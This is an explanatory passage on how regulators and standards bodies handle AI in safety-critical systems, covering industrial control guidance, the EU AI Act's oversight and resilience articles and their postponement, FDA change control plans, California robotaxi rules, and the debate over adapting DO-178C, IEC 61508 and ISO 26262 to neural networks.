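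In December 2025, security agencies from the US, Australia and other countries published voluntary joint guidance on using AI in industrial control systems. They advised against letting language models make safety decisions, and recommended human oversight and a way for the plant to keep running safely when the AI fails. A plant that follows the guidance could still use a language model to suggest a diagnosis, as long as the model cannot open a valve or disable an automatic shutdown.

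### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which covers several sectors, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them (Article 14). Supervisors must be able to override a system's output and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For an insulin algorithm, a safe stop would have to include a return to the patient's preprogrammed delivery.

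Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults and errors, and redundancy may include backup or fail-safe plans (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Recital 75*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system detects an anomaly or leaves its set limits. Neither text specifies a failure rate or a response time. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details, but they are late.

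The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles in July 2026, partly because of that delay. The rules for high-risk systems had been due to apply from August 2026.

| Product | When and how the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic control and in water, gas and electricity supply | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
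| Machinery, including industrial robots | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through their own sector laws, as lawmakers revise them |

A maker that sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares makers from reassessing products that work, but it also gives them a reason to delay safety improvements that would count as significant changes.

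### Approval of future changes

Regulators traditionally approve a fixed design, but software teams prefer to improve a product continuously. The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

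Suppose a hospital model detects 90 per cent of dangerous bleeds on brain scans, and its plan allows retraining if this figure falls by no more than 2 percentage points. With 200 bleeds in the test set, chance alone typically shifts the measured figure by about 2 points, so a worse model could easily pass or a better one fail. With 3,600 bleeds, the typical shift falls to half a point. Running both versions on the same scans also helps, because the comparison then depends only on the cases where they differ. The plan therefore depends on the quality of its test set, which the maker should refresh so that successive versions do not become tuned to it.

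Similarly, the EU AI Act does not require a new assessment when a system that continues to learn changes in ways that the maker specified in advance and the original assessment covered.

California's seven triggers range from a new level of automation to new days of operation, according to Covington, and the Public Utilities Commission's letter adds a larger service area. These examples concern what the fleet does and where and when it operates, but retraining can change how a car behaves on every street it already serves without changing any of those things. A stronger rule would also take into account how much the behaviour changes, which the company could measure by replaying recorded drives.

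### The dispute over older standards

Developers of safety-critical software usually follow the V-model, which the National Academies describe as a sequence that runs from requirements through design and coding to verification and testing. Under DO-178C, which follows the same logic, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have exercised.

A neural network can meet the formal requirements of this method without providing the assurance they are meant to give. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, so engineers can trace it to a clear requirement, and processing a single photograph may run every line. But the behaviour that matters depends on millions of learned weights, which have no such requirement. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 reflects this concern by advising against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity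 levels 2 to 4.

Many safety engineers want to adapt the old standards. ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the framework of ISO 26262 and adds requirements for the data and for the model's performance. A 2024 technical report from ISO and the IEC sorts AI components into those that existing standards can handle, those that need additional measures and those for which no adequate measures are known. Other engineers doubt that a good data set can replace a specification. Grosvenor and colleagues would let a learned model propose actions but leave every decision that affects safety to a validated reference, however high the model's confidence score.

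Manufacturers can reply that strict traceability would have kept Waymo's cars off the road, even though they have a much lower rate of injury crashes. They also have reason to fear open-ended demands. Commenters on California's rules objected that the state defines a safety case more broadly than UL 4600 does, but the department rejected the objection. The National Academies add that people's tolerance for risk varies with how new a technology is, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than airline passengers do today. This supports some patience with early systems, but the Wright brothers risked mainly their own lives, while robotaxis also endanger pedestrians who have not agreed to the risk.

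Regulators need a requirement they can apply consistently and defend in court. A phrase such as "unreasonable risk" can cover unforeseen technology, but two officials could reach opposite decisions on the same safety case. A fixed test avoids this inconsistency but may miss the danger. The FDA's rule for glucose sensors works well because testers can compare a reading with a correct value, but they have no such simple check for driving on a city street.

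The older standards still fit most of an automated system, including its chips, wiring, ordinary code and fallback controller. The main disagreement is about how much reliability a maker may claim for the learned part in a safety case. If the factory cart's detector is allowed to miss 1 dangerous command in 100, about 300 well-chosen tests without a miss can support the claim that it meets that limit, and an adapted standard can specify how to run them. If the same network had to fail less than once in 10 million hours, the tests would take 30 million hours, and the maker would do better to claim less reliability for the network and more for the parts around it.
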